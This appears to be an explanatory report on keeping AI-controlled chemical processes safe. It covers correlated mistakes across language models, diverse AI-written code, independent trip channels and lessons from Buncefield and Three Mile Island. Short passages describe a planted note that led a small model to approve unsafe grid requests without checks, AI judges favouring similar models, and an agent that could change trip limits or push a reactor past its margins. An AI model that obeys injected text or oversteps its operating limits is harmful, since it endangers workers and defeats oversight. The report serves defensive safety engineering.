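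Multiple versions can reduce failures even when they share faults. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on 0.0007 of the tests on average, while three programs with a majority vote failed on 0.00004. But their failure counts imply a rate of about 0.000001 for three independent programs, so a safety case that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40. Littlewood and Rushby add that the diverse software in Airbus flight controls has flown for many years, apparently without a critical failure.

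### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

AI models may have more in common than students at two universities, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of the 71 models agreed 60% of the time on average, against a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

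This agreement may arise partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. It could still be harmful, since Eckhardt and Lee's model shows how shared difficulty alone can cause joint failures. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

Models sold by different companies aren't necessarily different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A plant that bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

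Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply because both are right:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 81% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity score is a little under 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

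Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, which matters for any plant that uses one AI to monitor another. The study used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from controlling a reactor, and did not establish why mistakes become more alike.

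### Programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 23 models in five coding tools, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million further tests.

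More than half of the programs never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. The 13 programs written in Pascal, the language the students had used, had 419 joint failures when three were expected.

Most of the failures involved the specified check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Different AI models made this mistake in all three languages. A program that failed 419 tests in a million had only about an 8% chance of failing at least one of the 200 random acceptance tests.

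Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI is useful. The drop in the average overstates the benefit a little, because one bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and the other two members of a group could always outvote it. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting couldn't correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it, and this seems to account for nearly all the remaining failures.

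*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems, with 12 models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. It counted a program as reliable if it passed every test for a problem. Voting among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, which was 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was only 27%. Changing the programming language helped slightly, and changing the prompt made little difference.

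Joint failures were more common on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is discouraging for safety software, since trips are meant to handle unusual conditions. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake. An engineer who looked only at the test results might have thought these programs were diverse.

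The studies disagree about whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim's and Goel's groups found that they do, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Nogueira's group measured failures in code, which is closer to safety software, but used far fewer models and left out the largest ones. The stronger models released since these studies will probably write fewer faulty programs, but nobody can assume that their remaining faults will be independent.

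### If AI writes both the control and the safety code

Suppose the owner of the invented reactor asks one AI model to write both the cooling program and the trip program. The reactor meets 100 unusual situations a year, and one of them is hard. Each program has a 10% chance of mishandling the hard one and handles the other 99 correctly.

The cooling program then creates 0.1 demands a year, all in the hard situation, where the trip program fails one time in ten. This gives 0.01 accidents a year. Tests that cover all 100 situations equally would suggest a rate a hundred times lower, 0.0001 a year, because the trip program fails one time in 1,000 in those tests. The true rate could be even higher than 0.01, because that calculation assumes that the two programs' mistakes are independent in the hard situation, and programs written by the same model may well contain the same mistake.

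If the AI also writes the specification, a wrong temperature limit in it will cause the same error in both programs. If the AI also writes the tests, they may omit the same hard situation that it overlooked in the code. Knight and Leveson raised the same concern about people, and cited a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

Using a different model for the safety code should help. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, mixing models raised the share of the ideal improvement achieved from 27% to 44% for groups of three. But those figures come from contest problems, so an engineer cannot use them as a beta factor for a reactor. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) have little doubt that diversity improves reliability, but they consider it very difficult to say by how much.

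When a result is easier to check than to produce, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a simple guard that engineers can verify thoroughly. A trip that compares one temperature with one limit needs very little code, so a mistake is easier to find, whoever writes it. Littlewood and Rushby would accept a formal proof as evidence that such a program has no faults. An AI could write the proof too, if a separate proof checker confirmed it. The proof would show only that the program matches its specification, so someone would still have to establish independently that 100 °C is the right limit.

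If the owner keeps a complex trip program written by the same AI and cannot estimate how often it would share the cooling program's mistakes, the cautious choice is to assume that it shares all of them. The trip then counts as protection against a broken pump or a closed hand valve, but not against the AI's mistakes. In this example, the owner would have to plan for 0.1 accidents a year, or one every ten years, unless another barrier could stop them.

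## Separate sensors and automatic shutdown

A barrier that stops the AI's mistakes has to detect danger without relying on anything those mistakes could affect. In practice, it needs a complete channel of its own. *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from a British industry group called the 61508 Association, divides this channel into sensors, wiring, logic and final control elements, which are usually shutdown valves.

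### From the vessel to the valves

The channel begins at the *tapping point*, where an instrument connects to the process. The safety thermometer on the invented reactor needs its own metal pocket, because residue on a shared pocket would slow both thermometers equally. The pocket should also sit low in the vessel, so that liquid covers it during filling. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counts the connection as part of the sensor when considering reliability. A working pressure gauge is useless if a technician has left the valve between it and the vessel closed.

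HSE prefers sensors that give a continuous reading over switches that only change state at the limit. A broken switch looks the same as a working one until the process reaches the limit, whereas a continuous reading that stops changing can be a sign of a fault.

The safety signal needs its own cable, since damage to a shared cable could cut off both the AI's reading and the shutdown system's. Many plants send readings as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A broken wire carries no current, so the shutdown logic can distinguish a break from a low temperature and raise an alarm or shut the reactor down.

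The logic only has to compare a temperature with a limit, so a small separate controller or a few relays can do it. That hardware holds the 100 °C limit, and the AI has no connection that would let it change the limit. To change it, an engineer has to go to the cabinet with a key.

According to HSE, actuators, the devices that move the valves, are frequently the most unreliable part of a trip. The trip shouldn't use the AI's cooling valve, which may be stuck in the position that caused the danger. It needs its own valve on the feed, with a spring that closes it if the power or air supply fails. Emergency cooling is harder to protect because it needs water. If that water comes from the same main as the jacket water, one burst pipe can make emergency cooling necessary and also cut off its supply, however good the thermometer is.

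### What the AI and the trip can share

The safety system can send the AI a copy of its temperature reading, as long as the link is one-way and a fault on the AI's side cannot disturb the original signal. The copy is useful for comparing the safety reading with the control reading, as HSE recommends. A large gap between them would have revealed the mismatched transmitter described earlier.

Sending the AI a copy of the safety thermometer's reading becomes dangerous if the AI uses it to control the reactor. Suppose the owner removes the AI's own thermometer to save money, and the safety thermometer starts to read 25 °C low. The AI will hold the reading at 80 °C while the contents are at 105 °C, and the automatic shutdown will not start because it uses the same reading. The one-way link still protects the shutdown system from the AI's software, but not from a fault in the sensor they now share.

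Plants differ in how much else they share. The 61508 Association describes four arrangements:

- *Air-gapped* systems have separate controllers, networks and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers.
- *Interfaced* systems add a simple data link between the two controllers.
- *Integrated* systems connect separate controllers to a common network, sometimes with one workstation for both.
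- *Common* systems run control and safety logic in the same controller.

In 2017, the Association found that integrated systems were increasingly prevalent and common systems were still rare. Engineers can use the shared workstation to change the trip limit, which is a particular concern where AI is involved. The Association expects access protection to prevent inadvertent changes. This protection is a reasonable defence against an engineer who opens the wrong file, but a weaker one against an AI agent that writes control code on the same workstation with the engineer's permissions. Separate workstations for control and safety would stop the agent from changing the limit this way. The Association also prefers separate teams for the control and safety software, which would rule out using one AI model to write both.

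Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that the AI itself does not have to be safe if the separation is good enough. If a plant already has an independent safety function, they would require the owner to show only that the AI and any equipment added with it cannot affect that function. They see no reason for this to be a serious problem, since the owner has already shown the same for the old controller. That seems a little optimistic, because an AI often brings network connections and data stores that the old controller did not have. Their colleague Bye (2026) takes a similar view of nuclear plants in *AI and Operational Boundaries*. An AI might control a process within narrow limits if a separate system can shut it down, but the shutdown system itself does not seem ready for AI.

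Erratic AI behaviour is a safety problem as well as a reliability problem. Every time the AI pushes the reactor to its limit, it creates a demand on the shutdown system, and ten times as many demands mean ten times as many accidents. Winther and Fredriksen regard such behaviour as a problem of reliability rather than safety, because it usually results in an unnecessary shutdown. However, their design includes a device that returns control to the old controller when the AI performs badly, which should reduce the number of demands.

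### Hidden failures and proof tests

If the AI's cooling valve sticks, somebody will probably notice within the hour. The trip's feed valve may stand open for years, and if it sticks open, nothing changes until the reactor needs it to close. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of such a hidden failure grows until somebody finds and repairs it. A *proof test* is a deliberate check for hidden failures, and its frequency largely determines how reliable the trip is:

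*average probability of failure on demand ≈ dangerous failure rate × test interval ÷ 2*

The formula divides by two because a demand can come at any time. Just after a successful test, the chance of a hidden failure is close to zero. By the next test, it has grown to roughly the failure rate times the interval, so the average is half that.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* applies the formula to a valve with an illustrative rate of 0.016 dangerous failures a year. If the plant can test the valve only during a shutdown every four years, its average probability of failing on demand is 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.032, or about one failure in 31 demands. Technicians can also move the valve part of the way every three months while the plant is running, which reduces the average to 0.015. This partial test finds a valve that is stuck open, but not one that fails to close completely. Even hourly partial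 tests would not bring the average below 0.014, because the faults they miss stay hidden until the next shutdown.

The formula assumes that demands are rare compared with tests. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than one. With 0.1 demands a year and an annual test, the product for the hypothetical reactor is 0.1. If an unstable AI caused a demand every month, the product would be 12, and a real emergency would usually reveal the hidden failure before the annual test did.

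A test also has to cover the whole channel, because feeding a simulated signal into the logic checks the logic and the valves but not the thermometer. HSE therefore wants end-to-end tests at suitable intervals. It also wants written procedures for putting sensors back into service and checking that they are back, since a careless test can leave a trip disabled.

### Voting between sensors

A single thermometer can fail to detect a dangerous temperature, or it can read too high and shut down the reactor unnecessarily. Extra thermometers can reduce either problem, depending on how the logic combines their readings. In a *one-out-of-two* arrangement, either thermometer can trigger a shutdown, while a *two-out-of-three* arrangement requires at least two readings above the limit.

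Suppose each thermometer misses a dangerous temperature one time in a hundred and gives a false high reading once in ten years, which technicians correct within a day. The middle column of the table assumes that the thermometers fail independently. The next column applies a beta factor of 5%. The false shutdown figures exclude shared causes.

| Arrangement | Dangers missed, independent failures | Dangers missed, 5% shared | False shutdowns |
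|---|---|---|---|
| One thermometer | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Once in 10 years |
| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | Once in 5 years |
| Two out of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,300 | Once in 6,000 years |

A system that shuts down when either of two sensors detects danger misses the fewest dangers, but it has about twice as many false shutdowns as a single sensor. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree misses slightly more dangers but almost eliminates false shutdowns. False shutdowns affect safety as well as money, since an owner who loses a batch every few months may be tempted to bypass the automatic shutdown.

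More thermometers of the same kind do little about a shared cause. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, give this formula for three sensors, any one of which can start the trip:

*average probability of failure on demand = (λτ)³ ÷ 4 + C × β × λτ ÷ 2*

Here λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures, τ is the test interval, β is the beta factor and C is a correction for the number of sensors. If a single sensor would fail on one demand in a hundred, λτ is 0.02, and the first term is 0.000002. With a β of 5%, the second term is 0.0005 times C. Even if C were 0.5, shared failures would contribute more than 100 times as much as independent ones.

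If a technician calibrates all three thermometers against the same faulty instrument, they will give the same wrong reading, and voting between them will not detect the error. A different kind of sensor might reveal it. Voting between sensors also does not protect against the failure of a trip's only feed valve. If that valve fails on one demand in 31, as in HSE's example, the trip will fail that often even with perfect thermometers.

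### The time budget

A trip that works can still be too late. On the invented reactor, the five minutes between the trip limit and loss of control give the trip 300 seconds, and it uses up part of that time:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The thermometer catches up with the true temperature | 30 s |
| The logic compares it with the limit | 1 s |
| The valves move | 20 s |
| The emergency water stops the temperature rise | 120 s |
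| Total | 171 s |

This leaves 129 seconds to spare. At 4 °C a minute, the contents would peak at about 111 °C.

Real runaway reactions accelerate, however. If the contents warm by 4 °C a minute at 100 °C, and this rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, they will reach 120 °C in 162 seconds. The trip would be nine seconds too slow, even though the owner's simpler calculation showed a margin of more than two minutes. Lowering the limit to 95 °C would add 75 seconds, but a limit closer to the working temperature would cause more false shutdowns.

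An AI can use up the margin without breaking anything. Suppose it speeds up the feed because it has learned that this makes more product, and the reactor's contents would then warm by 8 °C a minute after a loss of cooling. Even if the warming didn't accelerate, they would go from 100 to 120 °C in 150 seconds, 21 seconds less than the trip needs. The trip is too slow for any steady rate above about 7 °C a minute. The thermometer, logic and valves would still pass their proof tests, because the fault lies in the designers' assumption about how fast the reactor heats up.

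HSE asks owners to show that emergency measures can handle the most extreme reaction, including the worst mixture of ingredients. The owner of this reactor would need to limit the feed to a rate the trip can handle, with something the AI cannot override, such as a plate inside the feed pipe with a small hole in it. The owner would also have to repeat the calculation before widening the AI's operating range.

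Detecting the cause rather than its effect can also gain time. HSE recommends measuring the flow of cooling water directly instead of checking whether the pump has stopped. A low-flow trip would start about five minutes before the temperature trip, but it would not detect a runaway reaction with another cause, such as the wrong ingredient.

### The Buncefield explosion

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at Buncefield, an oil storage depot in Hemel Hempstead, England. HSE and the Environment Agency jointly published the official account of what followed, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, after the criminal trials.

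The tank could hold 6 million litres. A gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. Three alarms, set at successively higher levels, used the same reading. A separate switch, set above all three alarms, was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

At 3:05 the next morning, the gauge stuck. The tank kept filling, but the reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so none of the alarms sounded. The supervisors usually relied on those alarms to know when to act. They had one screen for all the tanks, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The separate switch did not respond either, and petrol began to spill from vents in the tank's roof at 5:37.

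A vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and people outside the depot noticed it and alerted the staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. The alarm started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The fire engulfed over 20 tanks and lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday, but 43 people were injured, according to CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion, the highest of any British industrial disaster.

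The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the cause. The staff didn't always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

The switch had a test lever. Raising it simulated a full tank, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back into service. The lever could also drop below horizontal, a position meant for detecting low levels in other tanks. On Tank 912, this position only disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made the padlock's purpose clear. Motherwell's staff apparently thought it was to prevent tampering and left it off. After each test, the lever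 either stayed in the disabled position or was free to fall into it.

Buncefield's three alarms all depended on the same gauge, so when it stuck, they gave no more protection than one alarm would have. An AI that controlled the filling from the same reading would also have kept pumping petrol into the tank. There was time to stop the filling, because the tank took more than two and a half hours to overflow after the gauge stuck.

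The switch, by contrast, was independent of the gauge, and it failed because nobody had kept it working. The proof-test formula doesn't account for this because it assumes each test leaves the equipment in working order. At Buncefield the test could disable the switch, so testing more often would not have helped. The gauge's failures also made the depot more dependent on a switch that was often out of action, and management never examined the two problems together. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal.

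Several other protections were weaker than they appeared. The red emergency stop button on the control room screen had never been connected, and some supervisors did not know this. All control room staff could change the alarm settings, although the investigators found no sign that this affected the accident. Shortly before the explosion, the pipeline's flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. At the higher rate, even a working switch would have had 39% less time to stop the petrol.

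HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) addresses both failures. It recommends an automatic overfill trip that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge, with regular tests of the whole channel, using real liquid at the sensor where practicable. It also calculates where to set the trip in an example tank that fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. If the trip needs two minutes to stop the flow, another 40 cubic metres will enter, so the trip level has to be at least 8 centimetres below the point of overflow. If a scheduling program raised the flow by half, those 8 centimetres would fill in 80 seconds, less than the two minutes the trip needs.

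HSE also suggests using a continuous level sensor for the trip and raising an alarm when the sensor and the gauge disagree. If Tank 912 had had such a sensor, its reading would have started to diverge from the gauge's soon after 3:05, more than two hours before the petrol overflowed.

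## Checking one measurement against a different technology

A second gauge of the same make would probably have exposed the stuck gauge at Buncefield, because two gauges seldom stick at the same time. It would not have helped if the petrol itself had caused the error. When a liquid warms up, becomes less dense or foams, gauges of the same type all respond in the same way, so they can agree and still be wrong. Gauges that work by different physical principles usually respond differently, and the difference between their readings reveals the error.

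### Three ways to measure a tank

A pressure gauge at the bottom of a tank in effect weighs the liquid above it:

*level = pressure ÷ (density × acceleration due to gravity)*

The result is accurate only if the formula uses the right density, which is why Hamlett, writing for Yokogawa, says the method needs a liquid of constant density. If the liquid is 10% less dense than the formula assumes, the gauge reads 4.5 metres when the true level is 5 metres. In a straight-sided tank, the gauge completely misses a rise in level caused by warming, because the liquid expands upwards but weighs the same, so the pressure at the bottom does not change.

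Gas pressure in a sealed tank also adds to the reading. PI Process Instrumentation's *advanced level instrumentation improves performance and safety* gives the example of a gauge that shows 15 pounds per square inch, which means 34.6 feet of water in an open tank. If gas supplies 5 of those pounds, the tank holds only about 23 feet of water. The usual remedy is to measure the gas pressure at the top of the tank and subtract it.

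A radar gauge sends a microwave pulse down from the roof and times the echo from the surface, so the liquid's density has little effect on the reading. Foam can interfere with the echo, and Endress+Hauser's *Popular technologies for continuous level measurement* also lists extreme turbulence and heavy build-up on the antenna as problems.

A float rides on the surface. It sinks slightly deeper in a lighter liquid, but the error cannot exceed the float's height. Its main weakness is that it can stick.

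| Gauge | Lighter liquid | Foam | Warmer liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Reads low | Little effect, since foam weighs little | Reads low, since the liquid is lighter |
| Radar | Little effect | May lose the echo or measure the top of the foam | Little effect |
| Float | Reads slightly low | Little effect, unless residue makes it stick | Reads slightly low |

Pressure and radar make a good pair because no column of the table has a large error for both. Pressure and a *displacer* make a poor pair because a change in the liquid's density affects both in a similar way. A displacer is a heavy rod that hangs in the liquid, and the gauge calculates the level from how much of the rod's weight the liquid supports. An instrument manual on ManualsOnline describes a 50-inch displacer that reads about 5 inches low when the liquid's specific gravity falls from 0.9 to 0.8. A pressure gauge would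 also read low, by a similar proportion. Although the two instruments look nothing alike, ABB's *A dozen ways to measure fluid level* puts them in the same family for this reason.

### Comparing unlike signals

To compare two different gauges, a program first converts their signals to the same quantity. It calculates one level from the pressure with the formula above, and the other by subtracting the radar's distance reading from the height of the tank. It then raises an alarm if the two levels differ by more than a threshold.

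Suppose the radar's random error has a standard deviation of 2 cm and the pressure gauge's is 3 cm. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is:

*√(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 cm*

A common choice is to set the threshold at three times this spread, or 10.8 cm. If errors are normally distributed, two healthy gauges will differ by more than that in 0.27% of readings. At one independent reading a minute, or 1,440 a day, the owner can expect about four false alarms a day.

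If the pressure gauge develops a constant bias of 8 cm, only about 22% of readings will exceed the threshold. The first alarm will then take between four and five minutes on average, and there is an 8% chance that no alarm will sound in the first ten minutes.

A threshold of 7.2 cm would catch the bias in 59% of readings but give about 66 false alarms a day. Averaging ten readings at a time reduces the spread to 1.1 cm, so the threshold can be lowered to 3.4 cm, which catches the bias almost every time and gives a false alarm only once in two or three days. But each average takes ten minutes to collect, which is the whole process safety time of the invented reactor. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that persists, such as one caused by a layer of foam that lasts all afternoon.

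### False readings on a power grid

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested several ways of using a second data source on a simulated electricity network with 26 solar installations. In the simulation, an operator or AI agent asks to let some of the installations export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A safety gate predicts the new voltage and refuses the request if it would exceed the limit. The gate normally relies in part on readings that the installations send through a cloud service. An attacker falsifies those readings just enough to make a dangerous request look safe, and the false readings still pass the standard tests for bad data.

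| What the gate did | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|
| Used the usual data, with tests for bad data | 95% |
| Asked the same installations for their readings again | 94% |
| Checked its estimate for consistency with independent electricity meters | 58% |
| Added the predicted rise to the meters' own readings | 3% |

The consistency check resembles the tank alarm and failed for a similar reason. The attacker kept the false readings close enough to the truth for ordinary meter error to hide the difference. The last gate took the voltage at the independent meters, added the expected rise, and compared the total with the limit, without checking whether the sources agreed. A trip on a tank could use the same method: take the level from the independent gauge, add the liquid that will enter before the valves close, and compare the result with the point of overflow.

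However, the last gate also rejected about a fifth of the safe requests. Xia had made the test hard on purpose, and all of these requests were within 1% of the limit. Attacks designed against a version of this gate got 20% of unsafe requests through.

Xia also tried including the meter readings in the general estimate of the network's state. With both methods set to reject about the same share of safe requests, this method approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8%, because the false readings outweighed the meter readings in the estimate.

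Claude models that acted as the agent usually read the meters without being told to. But a planted note that verification was unnecessary led the smallest model to approve two unsafe requests without checking any meters, so the check should be done outside the AI.

### When two instruments disagree

If two gauges differ by 20 cm, at least one is wrong, but the difference does not show which. Averaging the readings is a poor solution. If one thermometer on the invented reactor reads 80 °C and the other reads 110 °C, the average is 95 °C, which is too low to start a trip that uses the average.

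When the two readings differ, the cautious rule is to act on the more dangerous one, which is the higher level for a tank that can overflow and the lower level for a boiler that can run dry. If a vessel can both overflow and run dry, neither reading is the cautious choice.

A third instrument can resolve a disagreement between the first two if it fails differently from both. If the density changed, a second pressure gauge would make the same error as the first, and a majority vote would reject the correct radar reading.

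If two readings disagree and there is no third source, the owner can put the plant in a condition that is acceptable whichever reading is true. On the reactor, that might mean stopping the feed, opening the cooling fully and taking control away from the AI. An operator would then have a fixed time to find the fault before the reactor shut down completely. The AI should not choose which thermometer to trust, since it may already have acted on the wrong one. Xia's gate similarly rejects a request that fails a check and sends it to a human operator.

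### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened because the pressure in the reactor's cooling system had risen. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A lamp in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

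Emergency pumps started automatically, and the Commission concluded that they would have prevented core damage even with the valve open. But the operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, the vessel below the valve, and feared that the system was filling up completely. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was without water for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods.

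The operators had two different physical measurements. Falling pressure suggested a leak, while the high water level in the pressuriser seemed to rule one out. They wrongly trusted the level, which shows how much water is in the whole system only while the rest of the system is full. Steam had begun to take up space elsewhere.

The same sequence had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell, the level rose, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was at only 9% power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

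More readings do not help much if people cannot use them. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind.

IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and says that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute. A control program can repeat the mistake if it assumes its commands were carried out. The AI on the invented reactor might record the cooling valve as open because it had sent the command to open it. A switch on the valve stem would show whether the valve had moved. A flow meter would show whether water was passing through the pipe, so it would also detect a closed hand valve further along.

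### Six kinds of diversity

US nuclear engineers have a standard list of ways to make two systems different. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303), a guide Preckshot wrote for the NRC in 1994, names six kinds of difference and ranks the options within each. The table gives one option from the top and one from the bottom of each ranking.

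| Kind | Adds most | Adds least |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An analogue circuit beside a digital computer | The same technology with its components arranged differently |
| Equipment | Fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers | Two versions of one design |
| Function | Control rods and injected boron, either of which can stop the nuclear reaction | A backup that mainly differs in responding later |
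| People | A different company | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Pressure and neutron flux | A second set of similar level sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | A different programming language |

The low rank of programming languages fits later experiments with AI-written code, in which Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the language helped only slightly. Preckshot also warns that a company with no experience of reactor protection will certainly be different, but may make basic mistakes that an experienced one would avoid.

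Products from different brands may contain the same circuit board, because two suppliers can buy it from one factory and put their own labels on it. Even so, according to the National Academies, guidelines from 1996 assumed that two digital systems were diverse enough if they came from different vendors, even if they did the same job. This practice was called "nameplate" diversity.

Of the kinds of diversity, signal diversity would have helped most at Three Mile Island. Preckshot recommends it for accidents that change what the main sensors read, because nobody can predict all the ways this might happen. Preckshot's ranking puts different quantities measured by different physical effects first, such as pressure and neutron flux, and different quantities measured by the same effect second, such as flow and water level when both sensors work by pressure difference. The ranking omits one quantity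 measured in two ways, such as a tank level measured by radar and by pressure, though by the same logic this would rank above using two radars.

None of this replaces independence. Preckshot assumes that diverse systems will fail together if they depend on each other.

Plant owners found the guide hard to apply because it did not specify which combinations were sufficient. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, published in 2010 as NUREG/CR-7007, tried to answer the question "how much diversity is enough?" It groups acceptable combinations into three strategies according to the technology:

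- Strategy A pairs fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital.
- Strategy B pairs different digital technologies, such as an ordinary microprocessor and a programmable logic chip.
- Strategy C pairs variations of one technology, such as two different makes of microprocessor.

The combinations draw on expert judgement and on practice at plants such as Sizewell B in England and Darlington in Canada, as well as in aviation, railways and the chemical industry. This is reasonable evidence of what careful engineers do, but it does not measure how often each combination fails.

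### Backups to a computer

Wyman and Johnson warn in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that identical software in duplicate reactor protection systems can fail at the same time, as identical software did on Ariane 5. This is the main argument for a backup that runs different software or none.

An analogue trip compares two voltages. On the invented reactor, one voltage would rise with the temperature and the other would stay at the value representing 100 °C. When the first exceeded the second, the circuit would switch its output and stop the feed. The circuit has no program that could crash, but its components can drift with age, so technicians have to check the setting.

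A relay is an electrically operated switch. Current through a coil holds the switch closed, which keeps the feed valve open. If the temperature contact opens or the power fails, the current stops, the switch opens and a spring closes the valve. Relays suit simple rules with a few conditions, but they would be clumsy for calculations, such as working out a level from a pressure and a density.

The programmable chip in Strategy B is usually a field-programmable gate array, in which engineers configure the connections between thousands of small logic circuits. Once configured, it can compare a temperature with a limit without running an operating system or a program. But engineers describe the circuit in a programming-like language and use software to convert it into a configuration. A mistake in the specification or in that software can still cause a fault in the circuit.

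Bye lists analogue backup, diversity and formal methods as traditional ways to secure nuclear shutdown systems. An analogue backup still needs its own sensor, like any other trip.

### Measurements outside the control network

Software can also look for suspicious patterns across all of a plant's readings. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 such detectors on data from a simulated chemical process and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely altered recorded data to imitate nine kinds of attack, seven of which were possible on the simulator. Blakely allowed the detectors false alarms on at most 0.1% of normal readings, or about three a day for a detector that checks every 30 seconds.

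For each attack, Blakely reported the best result from each family of methods. On the real plant's data, long-established statistical methods flagged almost every altered reading in seven of the nine attacks. The neural networks never flagged more than 12%, although they had reached 100% on one attack in the simulator. The statistical methods' results also dropped for an artificial flow oscillation, from every reading flagged in the simulator to only 6% on the plant. An owner who relied on these simulator results would have greatly overestimated how well the methods would work on the plant.

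One detector used only how fast readings changed. It rated a sensor frozen at a wrong value as more normal than a healthy one, because a frozen sensor's readings do not fluctuate. Detectors that used the values themselves found the frozen sensor easily. It is therefore useful to have different methods of analysis as well as different instruments.

No detector caught an attack that replayed old readings in place of live ones. The replayed readings were genuine and looked as normal as when they were first recorded. A data store that accidentally repeats an hour of old data could hide a danger in the same way. To notice the repetition, a detector needs information that has not passed through the store.

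Some checks are less independent than they look. *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) describes a monitor that found every attack in its data set with 0.36% false positives, but the monitor can take its readings from the plant's own data store. The hardware device in *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) reads sensor voltages from the controller's memory, so it depends on the controller to report them correctly.

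A mass balance can reveal a wrong level reading without a second level gauge. The liquid that enters a tank, minus the liquid that leaves, must equal the increase in its contents. In HSE's example tank, an inflow of 1,200 cubic metres an hour raises the level by 4 cm a minute. If the gauge reading stays still for three minutes, it is 12 cm below the level calculated from the flow. At Buncefield, about 1,400 cubic metres of petrol entered Tank 912 between the moment the gauge stuck and the overflow. A balance would have shown the problem early, provided that whoever calculated it had the flow reading. However, small flow errors accumulate. A flow meter that reads 1% high would put the example tank's calculated level 12 cm too high after five hours of filling.

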